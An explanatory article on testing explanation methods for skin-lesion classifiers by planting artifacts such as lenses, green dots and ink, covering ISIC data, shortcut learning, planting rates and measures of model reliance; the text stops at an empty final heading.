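# Testing explanation methods on skin lesion classifiers with planted artifacts

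## What is a planted artifact, and why test explanations with one?

A planted artifact is a mark, such as a ruler, an ink stain or a coloured dot, that researchers add to images so that they know which images contain it and where. Skin cancer researchers use these marks to test explanation methods, which are techniques for showing what an image classifier (a program that assigns each image to a class, here a diagnosis) bases its predictions on. They add the mark to the training images of one diagnosis, train a classifier, and check whether the explanation method identifies the mark as something the classifier uses. They also run the method on a second classifier trained without the mark. If the method identifies the mark there too, its result for the first classifier is very weak evidence that it relies on the mark.

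### The images and the marks in them

The experiments use dermoscopic images, which are photographs of skin taken without the reflection from its surface, so that deeper layers are visible. Dermatologists use them to look for melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration, or ISIC, keeps the largest public collection of these images. In 2016 it began running challenges in which research groups compete to classify them. ISIC counts 549,575 public images in its archive, but only some are dermoscopic. *IMA++* (2025), a paper on outlining lesions, puts the number of dermoscopic images at more than 120,000. Researchers usually train on a fixed release, such as ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 training images and appears throughout this literature.

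Many of the photographs contain artifacts. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) inspected 2,594 ISIC images by hand and recorded seven kinds: dark corners produced by the lens, hair, the borders of the gel that clinicians spread on the skin, bubbles in that gel, rulers, ink, and coloured patches stuck beside the lesion. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found dark corners in 9,187 of the ISIC 2019 images, more than a third, as well as rulers in 3,445 and ink in 621.

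### How an artifact becomes a shortcut

These marks matter mainly because they appear more often with some diagnoses than with others. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO* that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers turn up more often beside malignant ones. The dark ring at the edge of an image differs between devices, and therefore between clinics, so it can reveal which clinic the image came from. If one clinic sends in more melanomas than the rest, its ring predicts melanoma.

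Coloured patches, by contrast, appear in about half of the benign images and none of the cancerous ones in the selection of ISIC images behind *Interpretations are useful* (2019). *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports 9,209 patches among 19,370 benign images. A classifier trained on that selection could correctly label every image with a patch as benign without learning anything about the lesions in those images.

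Training does nothing to prevent this. It adjusts the classifier's weights until the predictions match the labels, using any pixels that help, whether they show a ruler or a pigment pattern. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease is called a shortcut.

Surgical ink is a well-documented case. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested an already trained melanoma classifier on 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. The classifier scored each lesion bare, with violet surgical ink on the skin, and with the ink cropped out. It correctly called 84.1% of the moles benign when they were bare but only 45.8% when ink was present, so it mistook 41 more moles for melanoma. The share of melanomas it detected rose from 95.7% to 100%, a difference of one lesion. The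 ink therefore raised scores for both moles and melanomas.

The lesions were identical across the three sets, so the results are strong evidence that the classifier relied on ink. Surgeons mark suspicious lesions before cutting them out, so the classifier probably learned this from training images in which ink accompanied melanoma. The experiment changed only the test images, so it can't confirm that explanation. In the cropped set, the classifier classified 97.2% of the moles as benign, well above its result on the bare lesions. Either cropping removed some other misleading feature along with the ink, or the classifier does better when the lesion fills the frame.

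### What natural artifacts can and cannot prove

Winkler and colleagues could compare the same lesion with and without its mark. Researchers who work from an archive have only one version of each photograph, with whatever artifacts it happens to contain. Bissoto, Valle and Avila worked around this by selecting images without altering them. In their "trap sets", artifacts that appear with malignant lesions in the training set appear with benign lesions in the test set, and vice versa, so a classifier that has learned to use the artifacts makes errors on the test set.

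One of the classifiers, an Inception-v4 network, reached an AUC of 0.526 on the trap test, compared with 0.785 on a separate teaching collection, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random malignant image above a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. A smaller network, ResNet-18, fell to 0.447 on the trap test, slightly worse than guessing.

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, later made the trap adjustable, from a random split to the strongest bias they could build, and applied it to ISIC 2019. A classifier trained in the ordinary way reached an AUC of 0.58 on the strongest version. The correlations between each artifact and melanoma in that version show how well the trap works and where it falls short. A positive correlation means that the artifact tends to appear with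 melanoma.

| Artifact | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| Ruler | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Gel border | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| Ink | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Patches | −0.06 | −0.32 |
| Hair | −0.28 | 0.30 |

Dark corners, rulers, gel borders, ink and hair all switch between benign and malignant lesions from the training set to the test set. Gel bubbles stay with the same class, and patches go with benign lesions in both sets. A collapse on the trap test therefore shows that the classifier depends on something that switched, but not which artifact. When the researchers replaced everything around the lesion in the test images with random noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the frame, the same ordinary classifier's score rose above 0.72. Much of the problem therefore comes from outside the lesion or from its apparent size, but this test still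 doesn't isolate the effect of the ruler.

The classifier might not be relying on any of the seven artifacts. In the 2020 study, the correlations between single artifacts and malignancy were modest before they were amplified, and Bissoto and colleagues thought it more probable that the classifier was using features that are hard to see, such as those left by small differences in equipment or procedure. Real artifacts also occur alongside other differences between images. Benign images with a coloured patch tend to show the lesion at a smaller scale, so sorting images by whether they contain a patch also partly sorts them by scale. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) raises the possibility that the smaller scale makes these images easier to classify, even for a model that ignores the patch.

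A given classifier also may not use every artifact that a network can learn to detect. Bissoto and colleagues trained separate networks to detect each artifact, and the ruler detector reached an AUC of 0.982, and still reached 0.881 with 90% of the image blacked out. Rulers are therefore easy to learn, but explanation methods are supposed to determine whether a melanoma classifier has learned them.

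### Three kinds of explanation

A *saliency map* scores each pixel or region of an image by its influence on the prediction, and is usually drawn as a heat map over the photograph. Grad-CAM computes the scores from the last layer of the network that still has a spatial layout, weighting that layer's feature maps by how strongly they affect the score for a class. Kernel SHAP estimates how much each region contributes by comparing predictions across many combinations of regions. With either method, a report of "ruler" is a bright patch over the ruler. The label "ruler" comes from the person looking at the map, or from a mask that marks where the ruler is.

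A *concept method* starts from a named concept, such as "ruler". Someone labels a few hundred images as containing a ruler or not, runs them through the classifier, and records its activations, the numbers that the network computes inside its layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict "ruler" from those numbers. A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction in the activations that represents "ruler". The method gives a score for each named concept, perhaps including "ink" and "hair". If the list of names is fixed, an artifact that isn't on it gets no score.

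A *counterfactual explanation* is a version of an image that a program has edited, as little as it can, to change the classifier's prediction. The user compares it with the original. If a ruler appears or disappears between the two, the method has identified the ruler as an influence on the prediction. Researchers can also make the edit themselves. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) blended coloured patches into ten melanoma images, five patches per image, to compare a classifier trained on patches with one trained without them. This measures the effect of an artifact that researchers already suspect, whereas a counterfactual generator has to produce the patch without being told to look for it.

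### Why a highlighted ruler settles nothing

Suppose a saliency map of a melanoma image highlights the ruler. The classifier may be using the ruler, or the map may be responding to the ruler's sharp black ticks, as it would for any classifier. Attia and Mukherjee describe rulers as high-contrast structures that attract both the classifier and the saliency method, so either cause could produce the same map.

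There is some evidence for this worry. Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, cite a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that many saliency methods produce maps that do not depend on the model's weights or on the class labels, and that often amount to edge detection. Grad-CAM was among the few methods that passed the 2018 tests for this dependence. It passed again when Young and colleagues scrambled the weights of a skin lesion classifier and the maps changed. These tests are weak, though, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong part of the image.

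Young and colleagues compared two classifiers with the same AUC of 0.85 on one melanoma image. One classifier called it melanoma with 0.999 confidence, and the other called it a mole with 0.996 confidence. For the mistaken classifier, the maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, and the researchers concluded that it had learned to use them. They may well be right, but they did not lighten the corners to see whether the prediction changed, so their conclusion depends on the maps whose reliability they were investigating.

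*Patchnet* (2017) reports a stranger case, in which Grad-CAM marked bandages on benign lesions as evidence of *malignancy*. If bandages were associated with benign lesions in that training set, as coloured patches are in other ISIC selections, a classifier exploiting them should have counted them as evidence against cancer. Either the map was wrong or the classifier had learned something odd, and the map alone doesn't show which. The selection of examples adds to the problem. In their 2022 study, Bissoto and colleagues showed maps that focused on rulers and said they had cherry-picked them. They reported numerous other examples but gave no rate. Without a rate, and without a comparison classifier known to ignore rulers, such maps only illustrate what the researchers already suspected.

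### What planting changes

Planting an artifact lets researchers compare classifiers that could have learned to rely on it with one that could not. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) inserted an artificial microscope lens into a chosen share of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, varying the share from none to 90%, and trained a classifier on each version. The classifier trained on the version with no lenses, the clean model, cannot have learned that the lens goes with melanoma. If an explanation method identifies the lens as important when this model is shown images containing it, that is a false alarm, which may come from sharp edges or correlations in the test images. As a second control, Rane and colleagues inserted a timestamp that appeared in none of the training sets, so even a classifier with a real lens shortcut could not have learned about timestamps.

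The experimenter can also separate the mark from the factors that usually accompany it. Real rulers are correlated with the clinic, the camera and the doctor's level of concern. Choosing at random which melanoma images receive a planted ruler removes these correlations, so a method that reports "ruler" cannot be picking up the clinic instead. Because researchers know where they put the mark in every image, they can score a saliency map against its true position without asking anyone to judge whether the highlighted area is close enough.

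A classifier trained on images with planted rulers could have learned to use the ruler as a shortcut, but it may not have done so if the lesion was informative enough. In that case, an explanation method is right not to highlight the ruler. The clean model may also respond to a planted mark it never saw in training. More than a third of ISIC 2019 images already have dark corners, and a planted lens border may look enough like them to trigger whatever the model learned from those. The training history therefore shows only what a classifier could have learned about the mark, and the experimenter still has to change the mark and watch the predictions to find out how the classifier uses it, if at all.

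## How are artifacts planted in skin lesion images, and at what rates?

Researchers can control an artifact by pasting it onto real photographs, drawing the whole image by computer, or selecting photographs that already contain it and choosing how many go into each class. All three methods let them control how strongly the artifact correlates with the diagnosis, but the methods differ in what else changes when the artifact is present.

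### Pasting, drawing and resampling

Pasting adds one known artifact to an image and leaves the real lesion in place. Before inserting artificial microscope lenses, Rane and colleagues removed 795 ISIC 2019 images that already showed one. They randomly split the other 24,536 into 19,622 images for training, 2,455 for choosing the best version of the network and 2,459 for testing, with the same mix of diagnoses in each set. They raised the share of melanomas with a lens in steps of 10 percentage points, which gave nine altered copies of the dataset besides the one without lenses. They trained a separate VGG-16, a convolutional network pretrained on other photographs, on each copy.

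Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, pasted a simpler artifact, a green dot, onto images from ISIC 2018, which has 10,015 dermoscopic images in seven diagnostic classes. The dot appears on 90% of melanomas and 5% of other lesions in their strong setting, and on 80% and 10% in their weak setting. They used DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder trained on natural images, and froze its weights, so only the layers they added on top learned from the dotted images. Those layers could use the dot only if DINOv3 already represented it, whereas the VGG-16 that Rane and colleagues used could develop new lens detectors during training.

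Generating the whole image lets the experimenter control the lesion as well as the artifact. For *DISSECT*, Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) generated SynthDerm, a set of more than 2,600 fully synthetic images, each 64 by 64 pixels. Their program varies the skin tone, the shape, size and position of the lesion, and whether surgical markings are present. A lesion is labelled melanoma if it is asymmetrical, has jagged borders, mixes two colours, or is too large for a 40-by-40 square, and benign otherwise. The markings do not affect the label, but they appear more often on melanomas.

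A classifier could label every SynthDerm image correctly without using the markings. This can't be guaranteed for photographs, because some melanomas look like moles even to experts, and a shortcut may be the only usable cue. SynthDerm is less realistic, though, because its images have no hair, gel or uneven light to make the drawn markings harder to detect.

Resampling uses real artifacts and changes only how often they appear. For *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) collected 12,563 clinical photographs, taken without a dermatoscope. Ink marking a biopsy site appears in 48% of the moles, 58% of the melanomas and 76% of the actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage). The researchers built one training set from only the 8,319 photographs with ink, so the rate was 100% in every class. For another, they kept those photographs and added half as many ink-free ones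 from each class, which lowered the rate to 66% in every class.

That procedure requires adding half as many ink-free photographs as inked ones, but actinic keratoses, basal cell carcinomas and squamous cell carcinomas each have fewer than a third as many. Pfau and colleagues must have repeated some photographs or left out some inked ones, but they don't describe doing either.

This ink was already in the photographs, so it isn't a planted artifact in the strict sense. Resampling to equal rates removes the correlation between ink and diagnosis, but ink can still be correlated with where a photograph was taken. The photographs came from three outside collections and the researchers' own institution. If one source used more ink than the others, ink would still be correlated with that source's cameras and lighting.

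| Design | Artifact | Images | Rates | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rane and colleagues | Pasted microscope lens, with a pasted timestamp as second artifact | ISIC 2019, 24,536 after exclusions | Lens in 0% to 90% of melanomas and no other class; timestamp in no training image, only in a varying share of the lens images in auditing datasets | VGG-16, retrained |
| Huang and colleagues | Pasted green dot | ISIC 2018, 10,015 | 90% of melanomas and 5% of other lesions, or 80% and 10% | Frozen DINOv3 with trained layers on top |
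| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | Drawn surgical markings | SynthDerm, more than 2,600 drawn images | Higher in melanoma than in benign lesions | Melanoma-or-benign classifier |
| Pfau and colleagues | Real ink, resampled | 12,563 clinical photographs | 48% to 76% depending on the class, 66% in every class, or 100% in every class | DenseNet-121 |

### Size, position and opacity

Pasting is a weighted average of two colours. For each pixel under the mark, the program computes

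new colour = (1 − α) × skin colour + α × mark colour,

where α is the opacity, and it leaves all other pixels alone. At α = 1 the mark hides the skin completely. Lower values let the skin show through, as it does under thin ink or gel. An opaque mark can also cover part of the lesion, in which case the experimenter has removed evidence of the disease as well as adding a shortcut.

Size determines how hard the mark is to notice. Huang and colleagues drew the strong dot with a radius of 10 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, so it covers about 0.6% of the image. The weak dot has a radius of 6 pixels and covers about 0.2%. DINOv3 divides an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and the weak dot would fill less than half of one. Because the weak dot is smaller and also less closely tied to melanoma, a difference in results between the two settings could come from either change. Separating the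 two effects would take two more runs, one with the large dot at the weak rates and one with the small dot at the strong rates.

The dot is placed at random, so the model has to recognise it wherever it appears. A lens border is always around the edge of the image, away from most lesions. Rane and colleagues also flipped, rotated, blurred and recoloured their training images at random, a common way to make a network less sensitive to such changes. A round border looks almost the same after a flip or rotation, which probably makes it easier to learn than a mark that depends on one corner. Their article doesn't give the size or opacity of the lens or the timestamp, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to take these from the released code. That code also fixes the random choices of where to insert the marks.

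Removing the 795 natural lenses still left some dark borders in the clean model's training images. More than 8,000 of the images with dark corners that Wegley and colleagues counted must have remained, and a network may not distinguish lenses from dark corners the way Rane and colleagues did. A green dot avoids this problem because nothing on skin looks much like it.

### From planting rate to correlation

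The planting rate is the share of a class's training images that carry the mark. Explanation methods, and the classifiers themselves, respond to how well the mark predicts the label, and that also depends on how common the class is. Suppose a share p of all images are melanomas and the experimenter puts the mark in a share k of the melanomas and nowhere else. The correlation between mark and melanoma is then

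r = √[k(1 − p) / (1 − kp)].

The mark appears in a share kp of all images, and every marked image is a melanoma, so the covariance of "has the mark" and "is melanoma" is kp − (kp × p), or kp(1 − p). The variances of the two yes-or-no variables are kp(1 − kp) and p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the formula.

ISIC 2019 labels 4,522 of its 25,331 images as melanoma, so the melanoma share p is 0.179. Rane and colleagues removed 795 images and don't state how many were melanomas, but p must still lie between 0.152 (if all of them were) and 0.184 (if none were). Throughout that range, a planting rate of 10% gives a correlation of 0.29 and a rate of 90% gives 0.94. They report 0.30 and 0.94 for their test images. The test set has only about 440 melanomas, so a 10% rate means about 44 lenses, and two or three extra would be enough to raise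 the correlation from 0.29 to 0.30.

The same formula describes the timestamp, with "has the lens" in place of "is melanoma". Rane and colleagues added timestamps to the test images in the copy of the dataset where 40% of melanomas, and about 7% of all images, have a lens. Adding timestamps to 10% and 90% of the images with a lens would give correlations of about 0.31 and 0.95, and they report a range from 0.32 to 0.95.

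For a rare class, the correlation r is close to the square root of the planting rate k, so it rises quickly at low rates. The natural rulers that Rane and colleagues had labelled in the same dataset have a correlation of only 0.18 with melanoma, which corresponds to planting a mark in about 4% of melanomas. Their lowest planting rate above zero, 10%, therefore creates a stronger correlation than those rulers have, and an experiment that starts there can't show whether a method would detect a shortcut as weak as the natural one.

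Rane and colleagues put the lens only in melanomas, so an image with a planted lens is always a melanoma, whether the rate is 10% or 90%. Correlation doesn't show this, though it matters for learning. A higher rate gives the network more examples of the lens, from about 350 training images at 10% to more than 3,000 at 90%. It also makes the absence of a lens stronger evidence against melanoma. About 16% of images without a lens are melanomas at a rate of 10%, compared with only about 2% at 90%. At the higher rate, a network could therefore do well by checking for the lens and ignoring most of the lesion.

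Huang and colleagues put some dots on other lesions too, which requires a more general formula. If the mark appears in a share a of melanomas and a share b of everything else, then

r = (a − b) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))],

where q = ap + b(1 − p) is the share of all images with the mark. ISIC 2018 has 1,113 melanomas among its 10,015 images, so p is 0.111. The strong setting then has a correlation of about 0.76 and the weak one about 0.58. In the strong setting about 69% of the dotted images are melanomas, and in the weak setting only half are.

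The lens planted at a rate of 40% has a correlation of 0.59, almost identical to the weak dot's. But every image with a lens shows melanoma, while only half of those with a weak dot do. A classifier can therefore rely entirely on the lens whenever it appears, but still needs information from the lesion when the dot appears. Papers should report both planting rates and the class sizes, because neither a single correlation nor a single planting rate determines how useful the shortcut is. Even these figures are only an approximate guide to its usefulness during training, since both studies adjusted the training loss to compensate for rare diagnoses.

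### Why a model without the mark is not enough

Rane and colleagues and Huang and colleagues compare their planted models with a clean model that never learned to associate the mark with melanoma, but whose training images also never contained the mark. If an explanation method reports the lens for the planted model and not for the clean one, it may have detected the shortcut, or it may have detected only that the planted model developed features for lenses during training and the clean model did not.

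A third model can separate these possibilities if it is trained on images with the mark in the same share of every class, so that a equals b and the correlation is zero. The mark then appears often in training but does not help predict the diagnosis. For example, to have as many lenses in total as the copy with lenses in 40% of melanomas, the control would need a lens in about 7% of the images in every class. If the method reports the lens as strongly for this model as for the model trained on the planted copy, it is responding to the lens being in the image, whether or not the model uses it.

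Of the four designs, only Pfau and colleagues' includes training sets with ink at the same rate in every class. Their three main models performed about equally well, with mean AUCs of 0.757 on the original mix, 0.746 with ink in 66% of every class and 0.753 with ink in every image. If performance had differed, an explanation method might have given different results only because one model was worse than another.

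If ink is equally common across diagnoses, its presence doesn't reveal the diagnosis, but its appearance still could, for example if surgeons drew larger circles around suspected melanomas. Pfau and colleagues checked for this by replacing everything except the ink with the image's average colour and training a model on the result. The model reached 28% accuracy, no better than always guessing the most common class, so this network could learn little about the diagnosis from the ink's shape and colour. Experimenters who paste in artificial marks need this check only if the marks vary, for example in size or colour.

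Planting the mark in different classes, one at a time, also helps separate a learned shortcut from the effect of the mark's resemblance to skin pigment. Pfau and colleagues suspected that ink affects melanomas and seborrheic keratoses (harmless, often dark growths) more than other lesions because it looks like pigment. They reached this idea by elimination and said that it needs confirming. If they are right, a dark mark could raise the melanoma score even in a model that never learned to associate the two, and researchers who planted the mark only in melanomas would wrongly attribute the rise to the planting. If they planted it in moles instead, a learned shortcut should push predictions towards "mole", while the resemblance to pigment should still push them towards melanoma.

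The planting rate needs adjusting when the artifact is planted in a different class. In ISIC 2019, a 10% rate would mark about 450 melanomas and give a correlation of 0.29 between artifact and class. Moles make up about half of the dataset, so the same rate would mark almost 1,300 of them, but the correlation would fall to 0.23. None of the four designs plants the same artifact in each class in turn, so their results for melanoma may not carry over to other diagnoses.

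### Keeping the mask and building the test images

A program that pastes or draws a mark can save the mark's mask at the same time, but real ink has to be located in each photograph. Pfau and colleagues selected ink by hue and intensity in 300 photographs, reviewed the results by eye, and used them to train a segmentation network, BiSeNet, which then outlined the ink in the remaining images. They counted an image as inked if the network found more than 100 pixels of ink. After a manual review, they judged the outlines as good as a person's in 95% of images, but they had no hand-drawn outlines to measure against. Any errors in the network's masks carry over into saliency scores computed from them.

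The experimenter then needs test images that differ in the mark and in nothing else. Huang and colleagues made several versions from the same photographs:

- an aligned version, in which dots go with melanoma as they did in training
- a reversed test set, with the dots moved to the other classes
- pairs of each image with and without the dot

Their clean model had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 84.6% on the aligned images and 84.9% on the reversed ones, so moving the dots didn't make the lesions themselves harder to classify. Pasting artifacts into images allows a complete reversal, which Bissoto and colleagues could not achieve in their trap sets because they selected existing photographs.

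The planting rate in the auditing dataset, the held-out images on which researchers run an explanation method, can differ from the rate in training. Rane and colleagues varied the two separately. They ran all ten models on one auditing dataset with lenses in 10% of melanomas, so any change in a method's score had to come from the models. Then they isolated the effect of the images by keeping the clean model fixed and raising the rate in the auditing dataset from 10% to 90%. For the timestamp, they kept the model trained with lenses in 40% of melanomas and changed how often a timestamp accompanied the lens. This tests whether a method attributes predictions to an artifact absent from the training images because it appears next to one the model was trained on.

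Some of these datasets contain very few marked images. At the lowest lens rate, about 44 of the 2,459 test images contain a lens, and adding a timestamp to a tenth of the lens images would mark about 18. Methods that learn a concept from labelled examples would have few to learn from, and a score could shift noticeably if a different 18 images received the timestamp. Repeating the insertion with several random draws would measure that shift.

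### Real artifacts and easier stand-ins

Only Pfau and colleagues use real ink. SynthDerm has drawn surgical markings, inspired by evidence that ink misleads melanoma classifiers. The pasted lens resembles an artifact that occurs naturally in ISIC 2019, so it is at least plausible. The timestamp and the green dot are stand-ins that researchers chose for convenience. Huang and colleagues took the idea of the dot from Adebayo and colleagues.

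None of the four studies plants a ruler or a coloured patch. The images that Rane and colleagues used do still contain 260 rulers and 184 sticking plasters, labelled and left as background. Wegley and colleagues found more than ten times as many rulers in the same release. Rane and colleagues list one style of ruler separately, which may explain part of the gap, but many of their images with a ruler probably have no ruler label.

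A green dot is probably much easier to find than a ruler. It is compact and has a single colour that skin lacks, so a network can detect it with one simple feature, and a person can recognise it at a glance in a heat map or an edited image. A ruler consists of thin dark ticks that vary in spacing, angle and length, may run off the edge of the image, and can look like hair. A method that misses the dot will probably miss rulers too, but finding the dot is weak evidence that it could find a ruler.

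## How do experimenters know how much a model relies on the artifact?

Experimenters measure reliance on the trained model by changing the mark in test images and recording how the predictions change. A high planting rate doesn't guarantee high reliance, because a network may fail to learn a faint or rare mark, or may classify the images well without it. Experimenters leave the explanation method out of this step so that they can later compare its output with an independent result.

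### Accuracy with and without the mark

Rane and colleagues test each model twice, once on test images with lenses at the same rate as in its training set and once on the same images without lenses:

accuracy gap = balanced accuracy with lenses − balanced accuracy without lenses.

The gap rises steadily with the planting rate, from 0.2 percentage points at 10% to 7.0 points at 90%. At 40% it is about 1.3 points, which makes the lens look almost irrelevant to that model.

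That impression is misleading, because of the way the formula averages. Only melanomas receive lenses, so the images of every other diagnosis are identical in the two test sets and the model classifies them identically. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct predictions over nine classes, so a change in melanoma alone counts for a ninth of its size. If a share k of the melanomas has a lens, and the lens raises the share of those melanomas that the model recognises by g, then

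accuracy gap = k × g / 9.

Solving for g gives about 18 points at a planting rate of 10%, 29 points at 40% and 70 points at 90%. If one of the nine classes had no test images, each figure would be a ninth lower. At 40%, about 176 test melanomas have a lens, and the model recognises about 50 more of them with the lens than without it. The accuracy gap of 1.3 points therefore corresponds to a large effect on the images that contain the lens.

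Much of the growth in the gap also comes from the larger number of lenses in the test set. Even a model that recognised every melanoma with a lens and missed the same melanomas without it would have a gap of only 1.1 points at 10%, compared with 10 points at 90%. The published gap grows 35-fold between those rates, but the effect on a melanoma with a lens grows only about fourfold. That ratio is rough because the published gap at 10%, 0.2 points, is rounded, and the true effect there could be anywhere from 14 to 23 points. To test whether an explanation score rises with reliance, researchers should compare it with g or measure the gap for all the models on one shared set of marked images.

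At 90%, the gap also implies that the model recognises well under half of the melanomas without a lens. This is consistent with its training set, where only about 2% of the images without a lens were melanomas.

Even g doesn't capture all of the lens's influence. If a model already classifies a melanoma correctly without the lens, adding the lens may raise its confidence from 60% to 99%, but the accuracy stays the same. The accuracy also stays the same if the lens corrects the prediction for one melanoma and makes the prediction for another wrong. And because no mole in these test sets has a lens, g doesn't measure how many moles the model would misclassify as melanoma if they had one.

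### Moving the mark to the other classes

A reversed test set puts the mark on the wrong diagnoses. Huang and colleagues compare each model's balanced accuracy on these images with its balanced accuracy on aligned ones, where the green dots appear on melanoma images. Balanced accuracy is 25.1 points lower on the reversed set for the model trained with the strong dot and 11.5 points lower for the model trained with the weak dot.

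The strong-dot model scores 58.1% on the reversed images, so it must score 83.2% on the aligned ones, where the model trained without dots scores 84.6%. A standard held-out test keeps whatever correlations the training set had, so it would not reveal that the strong-dot model depends heavily on a green dot.

The reversed test combines two kinds of error. The model may miss melanomas that no longer have a dot, and it may call other lesions melanoma because they now have one. With seven classes, missing every melanoma would lower balanced accuracy by at most 14.3 points. At least 10.8 points of the strong-dot model's 25.1-point loss must therefore come from other lesions that the dot makes it misdiagnose. The weak-dot model's loss is small enough that missed melanomas could explain all of it.

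The model trained without dots scores 0.3 points higher on the reversed images than on the aligned ones. This is good evidence that it doesn't associate the dot with melanoma, but weaker evidence that it ignores the dot, because both test sets contain dots. If a dot made the model slightly worse at every diagnosis, its accuracy could fall by a similar amount on both sets, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the drop. Huang and colleagues report 86.1% for their standard model on the ordinary test images. If that is the same model, dots lower its accuracy by 1.5 points on the aligned images and 1.2 on the reversed ones, either because they sometimes cover part of the lesion or because the model reacts to them.

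Huang and colleagues also adapt this test to properties that can't be pasted into a photograph, such as whether a surgeon removed the lesion or a doctor kept it under observation. They compare how well the model ranks images when the property accompanies its usual diagnosis and when it doesn't. On skin images, the AUC is 0.983 in the first case and 0.963 in the second. The gap of 0.020 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.037, so it probably isn't zero, but it is below the 0.05 threshold for reliance that they chose in advance.

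A gap of this kind can have a hidden cause. In a similar test on chest X-rays, researchers found a gap of 0.046 between films rotated by different amounts. Rotation leaves black corners on the film. The gap remained, at 0.051, after the researchers filled in the corners, so the model was responding to something else that differs between those films. They could not have ruled out the corners without editing the images.

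### The same image with and without the mark

Paired insertion measures the effect of a mark on each image separately. The experimenter runs the model on an image, adds the mark, runs the model again and compares the two predictions. If p is the predicted probability of malignancy, then over n images

mean change = (1/n) × Σ |p(with mark) − p(without mark)|.

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a rise in one image and a fall in another don't cancel. Experimenters usually also count how many predictions cross the threshold between benign and malignant.

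Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, ran this test on a DenseNet-121 classifier with an AUC of 0.869. They had not planted anything in its training images, but they suspected that it had learned to use black frames and rulers, which occur naturally in skin datasets. They inserted each of these artifacts into 884 test images. For comparison, they also inserted red circles, which do not occur naturally in the datasets they considered. The changes below are in percentage points.

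| Inserted mark | Lesions | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | Malignant | 30.8 | 62.4 |
| Black frame | Benign | 32.0 | 63.7 |
| Ruler | Malignant | 2.2 | 22.0 |
| Ruler | Benign | 1.2 | 19.9 |
| Red circle | Malignant | 2.3 | 15.5 |
| Red circle | Benign | 1.5 | 12.8 |

With the frame, the classifier called 228 benign lesions malignant, up from 31. Mikołajczyk and colleagues report the increase as 197 of 884 lesions, or 22.3%. Their description suggests that the 884 include malignant lesions. If so, the share of benign lesions that changed is higher. The average change of 32 points is more informative than the count of changed diagnoses because it includes lesions whose scores rose sharply but stayed below the threshold.

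The red circle provides a baseline for the other two results because the classifier can't have learned that red circles go with a diagnosis. Circles still move its predictions by about 2 points on average. Rulers move them by about the same amount, so the averages give no reason to think that this classifier learned a ruler shortcut. But the averages may hide a shortcut that affects some images. The largest change from a ruler was 22 points, compared with 15.5 from a circle, and a few rulers switched a prediction from malignant to benign. Mikołajczyk and colleagues define the change as a simple difference, so rises and falls may also have cancelled out in the ruler averages. They don't report how many predictions the rulers changed in total.

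The frame's effect is more than ten times the circle's, which is strong evidence that the classifier reacts to frames. But the circle is a poor control because it covers much less of the image. A frame of the same size in a colour that never occurs in the dataset would be a better control.

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) tested the coloured patches in ISIC images, which they identify as colour calibration charts. Their training and test data came from 21,804 images, with patches in 46% of the benign ones and none of the malignant ones. They trained only the final layers of a pretrained VGG-16 network to separate benign from malignant images.

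They then edited the test images by adding and removing patches. To add them, they cut patches out of benign images and pasted them beside malignant lesions, discarding every image in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492 malignant images. They removed patches from benign images by inpainting, in which a second network fills the hole with plausible skin. Finally, they inpainted the patches in the training images and retrained the classifier on the edited images. Changes in the table are in percentage points, and the threshold for calling a lesion malignant is a probability of 0.4.

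| Classifier | Edit to the test image | Mean change | Moved towards the wrong diagnosis | Crossed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Patch removed, benign lesion | 26.8 | 99.7% | 21.1% |
| Original | Patch inserted, malignant lesion | 46.2 | 98.9% | 69.5% |
| Retrained | Patch removed, benign lesion | 4.4 | 40.4% | 0.6% |
| Retrained | Patch inserted, malignant lesion | 20.6 | 93.4% | 33.5% |

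Counting the malignant lesions that a classifier misses because of a shortcut shows the danger to patients clearly. The original classifier detected 88.6% of the 361 malignant lesions before the patches were added and 19.1% afterwards. It missed about 251 of the roughly 320 it had first found, or nearly four in five.

The classifier's measured reliance on the patch also depends heavily on the edit. Removing a patch changes about a fifth of the benign predictions, while inserting one changes more than two thirds of the malignant ones. The classifier can recognize many benign lesions without the patch. Nauta and colleagues suspect that patches tend to appear in the easier benign images, which would make the effect of removal look even smaller. A single figure for a model's reliance is therefore incomplete without a description of the images used and whether the patch was inserted or removed.

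Another problem with removal is that inpainting can itself affect predictions. Nauta and colleagues checked this by inpainting random areas in test images that had no patch. The original classifier's detection rate for malignant lesions fell from 90.2% to 87.0%, partly because some inpainted areas covered the lesion. The retrained classifier's rate fell further, from 86.8% to 79.3%. The images with inpainted patches in its training set were all benign, so it may have learned to treat traces of inpainting as a sign of a benign lesion. The researchers consider this possible but see little evidence for it. The larger fall seems to me like some evidence, but not enough to settle the question.

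### Does a clean model really ignore the mark?

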